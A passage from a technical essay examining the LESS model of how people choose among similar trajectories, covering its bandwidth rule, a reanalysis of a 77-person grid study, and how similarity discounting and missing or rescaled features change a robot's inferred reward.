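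LESS does not correct for uneven density in aspects of a trajectory that the features omit. Among trajectories with the same features, some elbow postures may occupy more volume than others, and the model still predicts those postures more often. The choice and scale of the features also determine what counts as evenly spread. Bobu (2023) presents LESS in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, a dissertation on making a robot's features match what people care about.

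The estimate of g is poor near the edges of the feature range. Suppose the feature values of the sampled trajectories are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and σ is 0.1. A trajectory in the middle of the range has neighbors on both sides, but one at 0 or 1 has them on only one side, so its estimated density is half as large and LESS gives it twice the weight. With three features, a trajectory at a corner of the range can get eight times the weight. People often want these trajectories, since a reward that is a weighted sum of features favors extremes such as the shortest possible path.

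### How wide should the kernel be?

If the robot could use an unlimited number of trajectories, a narrower kernel would always estimate their density more accurately. With a finite sample, a kernel that is too narrow finds no neighbors at all, so the robot needs a rule for choosing σ. Bobu and colleagues choose the σ that maximizes

Σ log D(ξ) = Σ log Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

where both sums run over all sampled trajectories. They describe this as finding the density estimate under which the sample itself is most likely.

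As printed, the rule has no maximum. The inner sum includes ξ itself, and the similarity of a trajectory to itself is 1/(σ√(2π)), since the distance is zero. No term in the sum is negative, so for n trajectories

Σ log D(ξ) ≥ n log [1 / (σ√(2π))]

The right side grows without limit as σ approaches 0, because a very narrow kernel puts a tall spike on every sampled trajectory. This makes the sample look extremely likely but doesn't measure how close the trajectories are to each other. Following the rule literally would therefore mean choosing the smallest σ allowed. For a sample without exact duplicates, LESS would then be the same as the Boltzmann model.

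The standard repair is leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates the density at each trajectory from the other trajectories only:

Σ log Σ s(ξ, ξ′), with ξ′ ≠ ξ

Now a very narrow kernel scores badly, because it predicts that no other trajectory should be where ξ is. A very wide kernel also scores badly, because it spreads its probability over a huge range. For the four trajectories in the example, the two scores are:

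| Bandwidth σ | Score as printed | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 11.97 | −4,537 |
| 0.1 | 7.44 | −175 |
| 0.5 | 2.32 | −5.66 |
| 1.14 | −0.21 | −2.27 |
| 2 | −1.57 | −2.98 |
| 10 | −7.37 | −8.53 |

The printed score keeps rising as σ shrinks, and each further tenfold reduction adds 9.2. The leave-one-out score peaks near σ = 1.14.

The robot should leave the trajectory out only when it chooses σ. If it also left the trajectory out of D(ξ) when computing probabilities, the left path in the example would have a soft count of about 0.001 at σ = 0.5, and the model would predict going left with probability 0.998.

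Leave-one-out does not guarantee a good discount, however. At σ = 1.14, the probability of going left is 0.39, well below 0.5. The left path has no close neighbor, so only a wide kernel on the right-hand paths can give it much density, and that kernel also treats left and right paths as similar. If the sample also contains a second left-hand path at −0.9, the best σ drops to 0.11. The two left-hand paths then have a combined probability of 0.45, compared with 0.40 under the Boltzmann model. Four or five trajectories is a very small sample, but the example shows that one isolated trajectory can strongly influence the bandwidth.

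Exact duplicates cause a different failure. On a grid, where features are often whole numbers, every trajectory may have the same features as at least one other. The leave-one-out score then also grows without limit as σ approaches 0. This does less harm, because in that limit LESS becomes the earlier version that counts identical feature vectors, which still discounts the duplicates.

With several features, the factor in front of the published kernel also needs correcting. A Gaussian density over k features has the factor 1/(σ√(2π)) raised to the power k, but the published kernel has it only once. In a well-filled feature space with k dimensions, the sum of the exponentials grows roughly as σᵏ, because a wider kernel covers more neighbors. Dividing by σ only once leaves a score that rises with σ until the kernel is about as wide as the whole sample, so the rule would give far too wide a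 kernel even with leave-one-out. The error affects only the choice of σ, since the factor cancels from the probabilities.

The experiments may still have used a useful bandwidth, since a program that scored each σ on held-out trajectories, or searched only a sensible range, could have found one. The public record does not show whether they did. The project page, *Robot Models of Human Behavior* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020), lists a talk and the paper but no code, and *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee, 2020), the second author's dissertation, covers other work.

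A corrected rule still chooses the bandwidth σ to fit the robot's sample, and the best value generally shrinks as the sample grows. But there is no reason for people's sense of which paths are alike to depend on how many trajectories a robot draws. When the paths are shown on a screen and fall into obvious groups, σ hardly matters, because any value between the distances within groups and the distances between them gives nearly the same prediction. The model can then be compared directly with people's choices.

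## Do people choose paths as LESS predicts?

Bobu and colleagues tested the left-right example with 80 adults in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw a grid with a start, a goal, an obstacle in the middle and several ready-drawn paths. Their task was to pick a short path to the goal that avoided the obstacle.

One group saw the control trial, which had one good path on the left of the obstacle and one on the right. The two were mirror images, with the same color and number of tiles. The other group saw the experimental trial, which added two more paths on the right with the same color, length and number of turns as the one already there. Both trials included a bad path that was longer and ran through the obstacle, to catch people who ignored the instructions. Three people failed this attention check, which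 left 77.

### How the control trial stands in for the reward

Predicting a choice with either model requires knowing how much people like each path, which the instructions don't determine. People may prefer to pass on the left for reasons the researchers didn't think of. The control trial measures this preference directly. If people choose left λ times as often as right in that trial, then under the Boltzmann model the left path's exponentiated reward is λ times the right path's, whatever the reward function is.

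The predictions for the experimental trial follow from λ alone, as Bobu explains in her dissertation. With three right-hand paths that are all as good as the original one, the Boltzmann model gives

P(left) = λ / (λ + 3)

LESS divides the weight of each right-hand path by 3, so together they count as one:

P(left) = λ / (λ + 1)

This is the same probability as in the control trial, so LESS predicts that the two extra paths don't change how many people go left.

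The researchers set the densities by hand, at 1 for the left path and 3 for each path on the right. The study therefore tests whether people treat the three right-hand paths as one option, but not the Gaussian kernel or the rule for choosing its bandwidth. It also assumes a feature that separates left from right. All four good paths are the same length and avoid the obstacle, so a robot using only those two features would treat them as four copies of one path.

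### The result

In the control trial, 47.5% of people chose the left path, which gives λ = 0.475/0.525 = 0.905. With this value, the Boltzmann model predicts that 23% will choose the left path in the experimental trial, and LESS predicts 47.5%. Of the 37 people in that trial, 41% chose it.

The percentages and group sizes imply these counts:

| | Chose left | Chose right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
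| Control trial | 19 | 21 | 40 |
| Experimental trial | 15 | 22 | 37 |

The researchers compared the experimental group with each model's prediction using a chi-square test, which measures how far observed counts are from expected ones. Of the 37 people in the group, 15 went left. The Boltzmann model predicts 8.6, which gives a chi-square of 6.27 (p < 0.05). LESS predicts 17.6, which gives a chi-square of 0.72 (p = 0.4). Recalculating from the counts in the table gives both published chi-square values.

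Failing to reject LESS doesn't show that it is right, since a test on a small sample can fail to reject many wrong models. The researchers therefore added an equivalence test. It assumes that the true proportions differ from the prediction by more than some tolerance, then checks whether the data contradict this. They had not chosen a tolerance beforehand, so they computed the smallest one at which each model would pass at the 5% level, which was 0.22 for LESS and 0.39 for the Boltzmann model.

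These tolerances are distances between probability distributions. With two outcomes, dividing by √2 converts them into differences in the share of people who go left, about 16 percentage points for LESS and 28 for the Boltzmann model. The data fit LESS better, but they confirm it only if one considers an error of 16 points unimportant.

### Adding the error in the control group

Both tests treat the control trial's 47.5% as exact, but it comes from only 40 people and has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. If the true share in the control trial were 57%, the Boltzmann model would predict 31% for the experimental trial. The observed shares, 47.5% in the control trial and 41% in the experimental trial, would then each be within about 1.3 standard errors of those values.

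Comparing odds takes both errors into account. The following calculation requires only the four counts in the table and does not come from Bobu and colleagues.

1. The odds of left against right are 19/21 = 0.905 in the control trial and 15/22 = 0.682 in the experimental trial.
2. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.33. This is the number of options that the three right-hand paths were worth. The Boltzmann model predicts 3 and LESS predicts 1.
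3. On a log scale the estimate is ln 1.33 = 0.283, and the predictions are ln 3 = 1.099 and ln 1 = 0.
4. The standard error of the estimate is √(1/19 + 1/21 + 1/15 + 1/22) = 0.461.
5. For the Boltzmann model, z = (1.099 − 0.283)/0.461 = 1.77, which gives p = 0.08. For LESS, z = 0.283/0.461 = 0.61 and p = 0.54.
6. The 95% interval runs from 0.283 − 1.96 × 0.461 to 0.283 + 1.96 × 0.461. Converted back from logs, that is 0.54 to 3.27 options.

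The interval just includes the Boltzmann model's value of 3, so that value is not rejected at the 5% level, contrary to the published result. A one-sided test of whether the number is below 3 would give p = 0.04, but the researchers' stated hypothesis was that the observed share would differ from the prediction in either direction.

The data still mildly favor LESS. With the left-right preference fitted separately for each model, the counts are about 3.9 times as likely under LESS as under the Boltzmann model. The study was too small to make much stronger evidence likely. Even if LESS were exactly right, an experiment of this size would reject the Boltzmann model only about two times in three. Raising that to four in five would take about 52 people per group. Distinguishing 1.33 options from LESS's 1 would take roughly 800 per group, so the study provides little evidence about whether people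 discount similar paths completely or only partly.

### Were the three right-hand paths equally good?

Both models predict that people on the right divide evenly among the three paths, but the actual split was not quite even. With all four paths counted separately, the chi-square is 9.72 against the Boltzmann model (p below 0.05) and 5.76 against LESS (p = 0.12). The smallest passing tolerances are 0.36 for the Boltzmann model and 0.29 for LESS, closer together than before. The dissertation reports these chi-squares with one degree of freedom, but the p-value of 0.12 matches three, the correct number for four paths.

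The published values fit only two splits of the 22 right-hand choices: 12, 5 and 5, or 11, 8 and 3. Either way, about half the people who went right took the same path. Bobu identifies it as the path with the most tiles in the grid's rightmost column and suspects that people were drawn to it by a feature the models left out, perhaps distance from the obstacle. The uneven split could also be due to chance (p = 0.11).

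If the preference was real, it matters which path it favored. Suppose the 12-5-5 split reflects how much people liked the three paths. The control trial tells us only how the original right-hand path compares with the left one, so the predictions depend on whether the favorite was the original or one of the additions:

| Favorite path on the right | Boltzmann prediction for left | LESS prediction for left |
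|---|---|---|
| The original | 33% | 60% |
| One of the two added | 17% | 38% |

The observed 41% is closer to the Boltzmann prediction in the first case and very close to the LESS prediction in the second. The 60% that LESS predicts looks odd, because it means that adding options on the right would make more people go left. LESS divides the total for the three paths by 3, so the right side gets the average appeal of its paths. Adding two unattractive paths to a good one therefore lowers the right side's appeal, even though nobody has to take them.

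Other research gives good reason to doubt that people find paths of equal length equally attractive. In *Strategies for Selecting Routes through Real-World Environments*, Brunyé, Collier and colleagues (2015) showed 100 people 320 satellite images, each with two drawn routes of the same length, and asked them to click on the best route. People strongly preferred flat terrain and routes that started out straight, and had a weaker preference for going south. These effects added up, so people most often chose routes that were flat, initially straight and southbound. In 48 other images, one route was about 40% longer, and people still chose it 11 to 15% of the time.

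People favor some options over others even when the options are identical. Christenfeld (1995), in *Choices from Identical Options*, found that when a supermarket product filled four rows of a shelf, 71% of purchases came from the middle two rows, compared with the 50% expected from an even spread. In his route studies, people tended to pick the route with the latest turn. A preference for long straight stretches could also explain the favorite in the grid, since a path that spends the most tiles in one column has such a stretch. The control trial corrects for an overall preference for left or right, but it can't correct for differences among paths that its participants never saw.

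### One reward function or many?

The calculations so far also assume that the 77 people shared one reward function. If their reward functions differed, they could have produced the observed result even if each of them followed the Boltzmann model exactly.

Suppose half the people prefer the left side by 2.4 units of reward and the other half prefer the right side by the same amount. At β = 1, each person takes their preferred side 92% of the time, so half the group goes left in the control trial. With two more paths on the right, the people who prefer the left still go left 79% of the time, because their preference outweighs the bonus of ln 3 = 1.10 for the extra paths. The others go left 3% of the time. The average is 41%, which matches the observed share even though nobody in this example discounts paths for being similar.

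The difference matters for a robot because it learns from one person at a time. If this explanation is right, the Boltzmann model describes each person correctly and LESS describes only the average over a crowd. Individual differences of this kind exist in route choice. Brunyé and colleagues found that extraversion and sense of direction predicted how strongly people followed some of the preferences. Their participants each made hundreds of choices, enough to estimate each person's preferences. Participants in the grid study made only one choice each, so the data cannot separate the two explanations.

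*Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in a different task, in which people chose which of several items was most like a target item. The researchers collected one dataset with choice sets designed to violate Luce's constant ratios and another with random choice sets. They found violations and then checked whether a mixture of different kinds of people could account for them. They found that the population was homogeneous, so they attribute the violations to interactions among the options. Context can therefore change people's choices in a way that Luce's rule forbids, but the items were not paths and the study did not test a discount for near-copies.

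Nobody seems to have published a replication of the grid study. Bobu's dissertation, three years later, reports the same choices, and Bobu and colleagues' project page lists no further experiment. Transport researchers reached a similar view of the Boltzmann model from road networks. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) states that the model gives unrealistic probabilities to routes that overlap. Those routes share stretches of road, however, whereas LESS can treat paths as similar even if they have no point in common.

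### From drawn paths to moving bodies

Participants in the grid study chose between pictures, so an unsteady hand can't explain the result. But the task also left out most of what makes a robot demonstration difficult to model. The screen showed every option, and the paths fell into two obvious groups. A person guiding a robot arm past a laptop has no such list. They may think of two or three ways to go, or start moving and decide later, and the weight of the arm can make one way more tiring than another.

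Choices on a screen can reveal something about real movement, at least when people are choosing a route. *Road Climbing* reports two experiments, one with maps of college campuses and one in which people found their way around a campus. In both, people often chose the route whose first stretch looked most attractive, usually one that was long, straight and headed toward the destination.

People's walking paths also depend on influences that a single grid leaves out. The Psychonomic Society's *Stepping right when your next destination is straight ahead* describes experiments by Fu and colleagues in which people walked around a table and could pass it on either side. The two routes were identical, but where people had to go afterward affected which one they took. When a later destination was on the left, 33% went around the right side, compared with 62% when it was on the right. The effect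 persisted when people couldn't see the final destinations at the start and had to work out their location from a map.

That swing of 29 percentage points is larger than the difference of about 24 points between the two models' predictions in the grid study. A robot that records a demonstration only up to its goal could mistake this effect for a preference about the route itself. The walking experiments did not vary the number of similar routes around one side, so they don't show whether people discount similar routes when they move. A direct test would have the same people repeatedly guide an arm past an obstacle, varying the width of the gap on one side while keeping their next task fixed.

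## How does the discount change what a robot infers about a person's reward?

A robot that watches a demonstration uses the choice model to infer which reward would explain the path the person took. Bobu and colleagues claim that with the Boltzmann model, the robot under-learns from demonstrations that have many similar alternatives and over-learns from those that have few, meaning that its posterior changes less or more than the correct model of the person would justify. The correct model here is LESS, so the claim assumes that people actually discount near-copies.

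The proposed explanation is that a demonstration in a crowded part of feature space has many alternatives with nearly the same reward. These alternatives enlarge the normalizer and lower the demonstration's probability, which supposedly weakens it as evidence. A demonstration in a sparse part has few such alternatives.

### Clusters of identical trajectories

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah checked whether the claim follows from the mathematics. He simplified the problem by sorting trajectories into clusters with identical features, so a sparse region is a cluster with few members. Both models then describe a person who picks a cluster and takes one of its trajectories at random. If n(c) is the number of trajectories in cluster c, and β is 1 here and below, the models differ only in how the person picks the cluster:

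Boltzmann: P(c | θ) = n(c) exp(R(c; θ)) / Σ n(c′) exp(R(c′; θ))

LESS: P(c | θ) = exp(R(c; θ)) / Σ exp(R(c′; θ))

It is tempting to argue that the Boltzmann model gives a small cluster a low probability, so a demonstration from it comes as a surprise and should change the robot's mind more. That argument fails because Bayes' rule compares hypotheses, and a trajectory can be equally improbable under both. If the robot starts undecided between θ₁ and θ₂, its odds after a demonstration from cluster c are

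odds = exp(R(c; θ₁) − R(c; θ₂)) × Z(θ₂) / Z(θ₁)

where Z is the normalizer. The size of the demonstrated cluster multiplies the probability under both hypotheses, so it cancels. The exponential is the same in both models. Only the ratio of the normalizers can differ, because the Boltzmann normalizer counts each cluster once for every trajectory in it and the LESS normalizer counts it once.

Shah treats the Boltzmann normalizer as the dot product of two vectors, the cluster sizes and the exponentiated rewards. For fixed magnitudes, the product is largest when the vectors align, meaning that the hypothesis assigns high rewards to large clusters. If θ₁ fits a sparse demonstration better than θ₂ does, then θ₂ assigns that small cluster a relatively low reward, so its rewards probably align better with the cluster sizes. The larger normalizer for θ₂ then moves the robot further toward θ₁, which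 is over-learning. This isn't guaranteed, because the result also depends on the rewards of all the other clusters.

### One path on the left, nine on the right

Suppose one path passes an obstacle on the left and nine identical paths pass it on the right. Under the hypothesis "left", the left path earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. Under "right", the rewards are swapped. The Boltzmann normalizers are e + 9 = 11.7 for "left" and 1 + 9e = 25.5 for "right". The LESS normalizer is e + 1 = 3.7 for both.

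| Demonstration | Model | Probability under "left" | Probability under "right" | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The left path | Boltzmann | 0.232 | 0.039 | 5.9 to 1 for "left" |
| The left path | LESS | 0.731 | 0.269 | 2.7 to 1 for "left" |
| One of the right paths | Boltzmann | 0.085 | 0.107 | 1.25 to 1 for "right" |
| One of the right paths | LESS | 0.030 | 0.081 | 2.7 to 1 for "right" |

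In this example, if the person follows LESS, either demonstration should produce odds of 2.7 to 1, but a robot that uses the Boltzmann model learns too much from the left path and almost nothing from a right one.

The low probability of the left path does not cause the over-learning, however. If we add 1,000 roundabout paths that share the same features and earn 0 under both hypotheses, the Boltzmann probability of the left path under "left" falls from 0.23 to 0.003. But the odds for "left" also fall, from 5.9 to 2.8, because the new paths add the same amount to both normalizers and bring their ratio close to 1. The odds under LESS stay at 2.7.

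### A sparse demonstration that teaches too little

The claim can also fail outright. In a variant of the ten-path example, a second obstacle stands beside the first, and an eleventh path runs through the gap between them. The robot now considers two different hypotheses. Under "around", the ten original paths earn 1 and the path through the gap earns 0. Under "between", only the path through the gap earns 1.

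The person again demonstrates the left path, which has no copies. The Boltzmann normalizers are 10e + 1 = 28.2 for "around" and 10 + e = 12.7 for "between", so the odds for "around" are

e × 12.7 / 28.2 = 1.2

LESS treats the nine right-hand paths as one option, so with the left path and the path through the gap there are three options. The normalizers are 2e + 1 = 6.4 and 2 + e = 4.7, and the odds for "around" are 2.0. The Boltzmann model therefore under-learns from a demonstration in a sparse region, the opposite of what Bobu and colleagues predict. This happens because the hypothesis that fits the left path also assigns a high reward to the nine right-hand paths, which makes its normalizer larger.

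If the person had demonstrated one of the nine right-hand paths instead, each model would have given the same odds as it did for the left path. The two kinds of path earn the same rewards under each hypothesis, and the number of copies cancels in the ratio.

### The same factor for every demonstration

The pattern in these examples is general and also holds for the full LESS model with its similarity kernel. The feature density D(ξ), like n(c), does not depend on θ, so it cancels when two hypotheses are compared. For any pair of hypotheses, the Boltzmann odds therefore differ from the LESS odds by a factor that is the same for every demonstration.

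The factor has a simple meaning. Dividing a hypothesis's Boltzmann normalizer by its LESS normalizer gives

Σ n(c) exp(R(c; θ)) / Σ exp(R(c; θ)) = Σ n(c) P(c | θ)

where P is the LESS probability. The right side is the average size of the cluster that a person with reward θ would choose from, according to LESS. In the full model, the soft count D takes the place of n. Relative to LESS, the Boltzmann model therefore penalizes any hypothesis under which the person would tend to choose crowded trajectories, whatever the person actually demonstrates.

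In the left-right example, the average cluster size is 3.15 under "left" and 6.85 under "right". Every demonstration multiplies a Boltzmann robot's odds on "left" by an extra factor of 2.17, the ratio of these two sizes. Multiplying 2.7 by this factor gives the 5.9 for a left demonstration, and dividing by it gives the 1.25 for a right one.

The earlier mug example, with its hypotheses "hurry" and "careful", shows how this can mislead a robot. Suppose the choice set now contains nine identical copies of the direct trajectory and one each of the middle and wide ones:

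| Demonstration | LESS odds | Boltzmann odds |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 7.4 to 1 for "hurry" | 2.0 to 1 for "hurry" |
| Middle | even | 3.7 to 1 for "careful" |
| Wide | 7.4 to 1 for "careful" | 27 to 1 for "careful" |

Under LESS, the middle trajectory carries no information about whether the person is careful, but a Boltzmann robot treats it as moderate evidence of caution. In every row, the Boltzmann model favors "careful" by an extra factor of 3.7 relative to LESS, which grows to about 50 after three independent demonstrations.

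The claim about sparse and dense regions is still a useful rule of thumb. Rewards usually change gradually with the features, so a hypothesis that explains a path in a sparse region tends to predict other paths from that region. Such a hypothesis has a low average density, and the Boltzmann model favors it too strongly. The rule fails when the hypothesis also gives high rewards to a dense region.

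### Simulated people in a grid world

Bobu and colleagues tested the effect on inference with simulated people, whose true rewards they could set. In a grid world with two objects, each person moved from a start to a goal and preferred to stay close to or far from each object. The researchers fixed a reward and a value of β, then sampled demonstrations from either LESS or the Boltzmann model. A robot inferred the reward from the same demonstrations twice, once with each model.

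The experiment used eight reward settings and 150 random seeds, for a total of 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each way of generating them. The two measures were the posterior probability the robot gave to the true reward and whether that reward was the most probable. On both measures, LESS inference did better on average when the demonstrations came from LESS, and Boltzmann inference did better when they came from the Boltzmann model (p < 0.001 for each comparison).

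The test of this crossover gave F(1, 1199) = 965.06 for the posterior probability. This implies that the average benefit of using the matching model was about 0.9 times its standard deviation across the 1,200 combinations of reward and seed, so the benefit was substantial but varied a lot from case to case. The p-values are tiny mostly because the test used many simulated seeds, which add no evidence about rewards other than the eight tested.

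For some rewards, the mismatched model had the higher average posterior. Bobu and colleagues examine two sets of demonstrations in detail, and judging by the plots they refer to, both sets come from such reward settings.

In one set of demonstrations drawn from LESS, the true reward was for staying far from both objects. Most demonstrations did so and lay in a very sparse part of feature space. Two passed closer to the bottom object and lay in a somewhat denser part. LESS inference split probability between a reward for avoiding both objects and a reward for avoiding only the top one, with indifference to the bottom one. Boltzmann inference assigned high probability to the first reward, which was correct.

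Bobu and colleagues explain that the Boltzmann model learned mostly from the sparse demonstrations and almost nothing from the other two. They add that the model succeeded by luck, because the robot could have been just as confident about the wrong reward if the two paths near the bottom object had been the sparse ones. They later give a similar explanation for pooled demonstrations on a robot arm.

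Their warning is right, but the mechanism is different. The extra factor is the same for every demonstration, so the Boltzmann model cannot discount two of them relative to the rest. The factor favors "avoid both" by the same amount each time, presumably because that reward leads people to less crowded paths. With enough demonstrations, the accumulated effect outweighs the evidence from the two exceptions.

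The other set of demonstrations, drawn from the Boltzmann model, lay in a dense region. LESS inference concentrated the posterior on the true reward, while Boltzmann inference left it spread over many alternatives.

In the left-right example, a Boltzmann robot's extra push toward "left" can help or hurt when the person follows LESS. If the person prefers the left, the push helps the robot reach the correct answer sooner. If the person prefers the right, it hurts. On average, that person goes right 73 times in 100 and left 27 times, but each right demonstration multiplies the robot's odds for "right" by only 1.25, while each left one multiplies its odds for "left" by 5.9. After 100 demonstrations, the robot is almost certain that the person prefers the left.

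LESS inference can fail in the same way. A person who follows the Boltzmann model and prefers the left still goes right 77% of the time, because nine paths lead there. A robot using LESS would treat these demonstrations as strong evidence that the person prefers the right, and more demonstrations would increase its confidence in the wrong reward.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, found that a robot can also benefit from being wrong about which demonstrations the person could have given. In their simulations, the robot tended to become overconfident when it left out some of the person's options but not the best one, and underconfident when it added options the person did not have. They also proved that if the person would give the same demonstration from either of two choice sets, swapping the robot's set with the person's exactly reverses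 the effect of the mistake, so any such mistake that hurts the robot has a counterpart that helps it.

### Why the matching model should win on average

Probability theory nearly guarantees the crossover in the simulation. The robot's posterior is a forecast of the true reward, and statisticians grade forecasts with scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the outcome's true distribution. When true rewards follow the robot's prior and people follow its model, Bayes' rule produces that distribution, so no other posterior can do better on average under a proper rule.

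Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth, is a proper score (lower values are better). Checking whether the most probable reward is the true one is another. The average posterior probability of the truth is not proper, although it looks like a natural measure. The left-right example shows the difference. The table averages over people who prefer the left and people who prefer the right, after one demonstration each:

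| How the person chooses | Model the robot uses | Log loss | Average posterior of the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LESS | LESS | 0.58 | 0.607 |
| LESS | Boltzmann | 0.64 | 0.595 |
| Boltzmann | LESS | 0.72 | 0.545 |
| Boltzmann | Boltzmann | 0.65 | 0.540 |

Without any demonstration, the log loss is 0.69. For both kinds of people, log loss is lower under the model that matches their behavior, but LESS has a slightly higher average posterior even when people follow the Boltzmann model. Average posterior favors overconfidence, so the theory did not guarantee the crossover that Bobu and colleagues found with it, in which each model does better on the people it describes. The crossover in the share of correct top guesses was predictable from the theory if the eight test rewards matched the robot's prior.

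In the same table, LESS inference on a Boltzmann person scores worse than the robot's initial belief. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found such failures in larger simulations of people with biases such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism. When the robot used a default Boltzmann model instead of the correct one, its inference could be so poor that it would have been better off ignoring the demonstrations. A model with the right type of bias often beat the default even when the bias had the wrong strength.

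Each model performs best when the simulated people choose according to that model, so the simulation cannot show which one a robot should use with real people. The case for using LESS to infer rewards depends on whether real people choose as LESS predicts, and the grid study with 77 people favors LESS only mildly.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) examine how accurately a robot must model a person to infer their reward. They measure the model's error by its KL divergence from the person's actual behavior, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For problems with continuous actions, they prove that even a tiny divergence can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Their proof constructs a person who deviates from the model at exactly the actions in the robot's data, a case they consider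 unlikely in practice.

The reassuring result requires an additional condition: the logarithm of each choice probability must curve downward strongly enough as the reward weights θ change. If c measures the minimum curvature, then

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

Both LESS and the Boltzmann model meet this condition for rewards that are weighted sums of features, as long as the weights stay within fixed limits and the features vary independently across the choice set. If the person's real behavior also meets it, a better model of people lowers the upper bound on the robot's error. The error itself can still rise in particular cases, as it did when the Boltzmann model was right by luck.

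People may also discount similar paths only in part, which would put them between the two models. Suppose a person treats the nine right-hand paths as w separate options, where w = 1 corresponds to LESS and w = 9 to the Boltzmann model. For a single demonstration in the left-right example, LESS inference has a lower log loss than Boltzmann inference when w is below about 2.4. In the grid study, three paths counted as about 1.33 options. If tripling the number of paths again had the same effect, nine would count as 1.33², or about 1.8, which favors LESS. But at the upper end of the study's 95% interval, nine paths would count as more than ten options.

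## What happens when the robot measures similarity with the wrong features?

Robot designers usually choose features because they affect the reward. *Improving through Interaction* (2026), which studies robots that learn from people's rankings of trajectories, gives minimum distance to an obstacle as an example of such a feature. LESS also uses features to measure how similar trajectories are, and a list that includes every feature relevant to the reward can still lack some that are needed to measure similarity.

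In the grid example, 70 shortest paths lead to goal A and one leads to goal B, and all 71 are eight steps long. If the person cares only about path length and the robot uses length as its only feature, the robot treats all 71 paths as identical. LESS then divides every weight by 71, which cancels when the robot normalizes, so A remains 70 times as likely as B, just as in the Boltzmann model.

The robot can fix this by adding the goal's location as a feature with a reward weight of zero. The goals are 5.7 cells apart, so a kernel with a one-cell bandwidth gives them almost no similarity, and the odds become even.

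Adding more features can undo the improvement. The following table uses the version of LESS that counts only identical feature vectors:

| Features used for similarity | Groups among the 71 paths | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | 70 to 1 |
| Length and goal | 2 | 1 to 1 |
| Length and average position | 18 | 17 to 1 |
| Length and every waypoint | 71 | 70 to 1 |

The paths to A have 17 different average positions, so LESS counts them as 17 options. A Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of half a cell treats nearby positions as similar, which lowers the odds to about 2 to 1. If every waypoint is a feature, no two paths match, so exact counting leaves every path at full weight.

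Bobu and colleagues treat trajectories with the same features as equivalent because, they say, the features capture everything relevant to the reward. In a later example, a person cares only about efficiency but still sees the paths to the right of an obstacle as similar. Similarity can therefore depend on features that the reward ignores.

### Simulated people with two extra features

Bobu and colleagues sampled demonstrations from LESS, with simulated people who judged similarity partly by a trajectory's average x and y position. These two features did not affect the trajectory's reward, and the robot did not have them. LESS inference still gave the true reward a higher posterior probability than Boltzmann inference did, and it was more likely to rank that reward first (p < 0.001 for both).

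The researchers say it is unclear whether LESS tolerates missing features or did better only because LESS generated the demonstrations. The experiment compared the two models but did not include a robot that knew all the features, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the robot loses when features are missing.

These particular features may also have been easy to do without. The rewards depended on how close a trajectory came to two objects, and a point's distances from two fixed objects narrow its position to at most two places. Trajectories with similar distances from both objects will therefore often have similar average positions.

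Whether a missing feature does harm depends on where it changes the density. Let D_person be the density according to the person's sense of similarity and D_robot the density according to the robot's. Dividing the robot's normalizer for a reward θ by the correct one gives

Z_robot(θ) / Z_person(θ) = Σ [D_person(ξ) / D_robot(ξ)] P(ξ | θ)

where P is the probability that the person actually chooses ξ. If the robot overestimates every density by the same factor, this ratio is the same for every θ and the posterior is correct. The inference goes wrong only if the error is larger for the trajectories that one reward favors than for those that another favors.

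In the earlier example with one path on the left and nine on the right, suppose the person notices something about the floor that divides the nine paths into three groups of three. The person then chooses among four options, but a robot that can't sense the floor can distinguish only two. After a demonstration of the left path, the correct odds are 4.4 to 1 that the person prefers the left. The robot's odds remain 2.7 to 1 under LESS and 5.9 to 1 under the Boltzmann model, and the Boltzmann figure is closer in ratio to the correct odds. Averaged over people who prefer either side, the Boltzmann model also has the lower log loss, 0.617 against 0.630 for LESS.

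Bobu and colleagues describe a worst case in which a hidden feature sets every option apart. A person who follows LESS then behaves almost as the Boltzmann model predicts, and a robot using Boltzmann inference could do better than one using LESS. They consider this case adversarial and expect LESS to remain preferable in practice. However, in the floor example, three groups are enough to reverse the ranking, so the hidden feature doesn't have to separate every path.

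### Changing a feature's units

The published kernel has one bandwidth σ for all features, so the units of a feature determine how much it counts. Suppose the robot compares one trajectory with two others. One of them stays 5 centimeters farther from the laptop on average but has the same length, and the other is 30 centimeters longer but stays equally far from the laptop. Length is in meters throughout:

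| Unit of laptop distance | σ | Similarity to the one farther from the laptop | Similarity to the longer one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meters | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Centimeters | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Centimeters | 10 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The change of units need not affect the reward. If the person gains 10 points per meter of distance from the laptop, the robot can write that as 0.1 points per centimeter, and the Boltzmann model makes the same predictions. But LESS now gives different discounts, and no new value of σ restores the old ones, because the longer trajectory is now the more similar of the two, whereas in meters it was the one farther from the laptop.

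The problem is harder to avoid when features measure different kinds of quantities. In their tests on a robot arm, Bobu and colleagues combine distances with a sum of squared velocities, and there is no conversion factor between them.

A robot can divide each feature by its spread in the sample, which makes the units cancel. This assumes that people find a typical difference in one feature as noticeable as a typical difference in any other. Dividing by the spread also makes the discount depend on the sample, since a few very long trajectories would make differences in length among the others look small.

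Scaling each feature by its reward weight would be worse. The weights are unknown to the robot, and in the grid example the goal's location has a weight of zero, so scaling would remove that feature from the comparison and bring back the 70-to-1 odds.

### Adding more features

A longer list of features also makes density harder to estimate. Suppose that each feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, independently of the others, and that σ is 0.1. The table shows how much similarity a trajectory in the middle of the range has to the rest of a 1,000-trajectory sample, and how large the sample would have to be to keep that total at its one-feature level:

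| Number of features | Total similarity to the other trajectories | Sample size needed |
|---|---|---|
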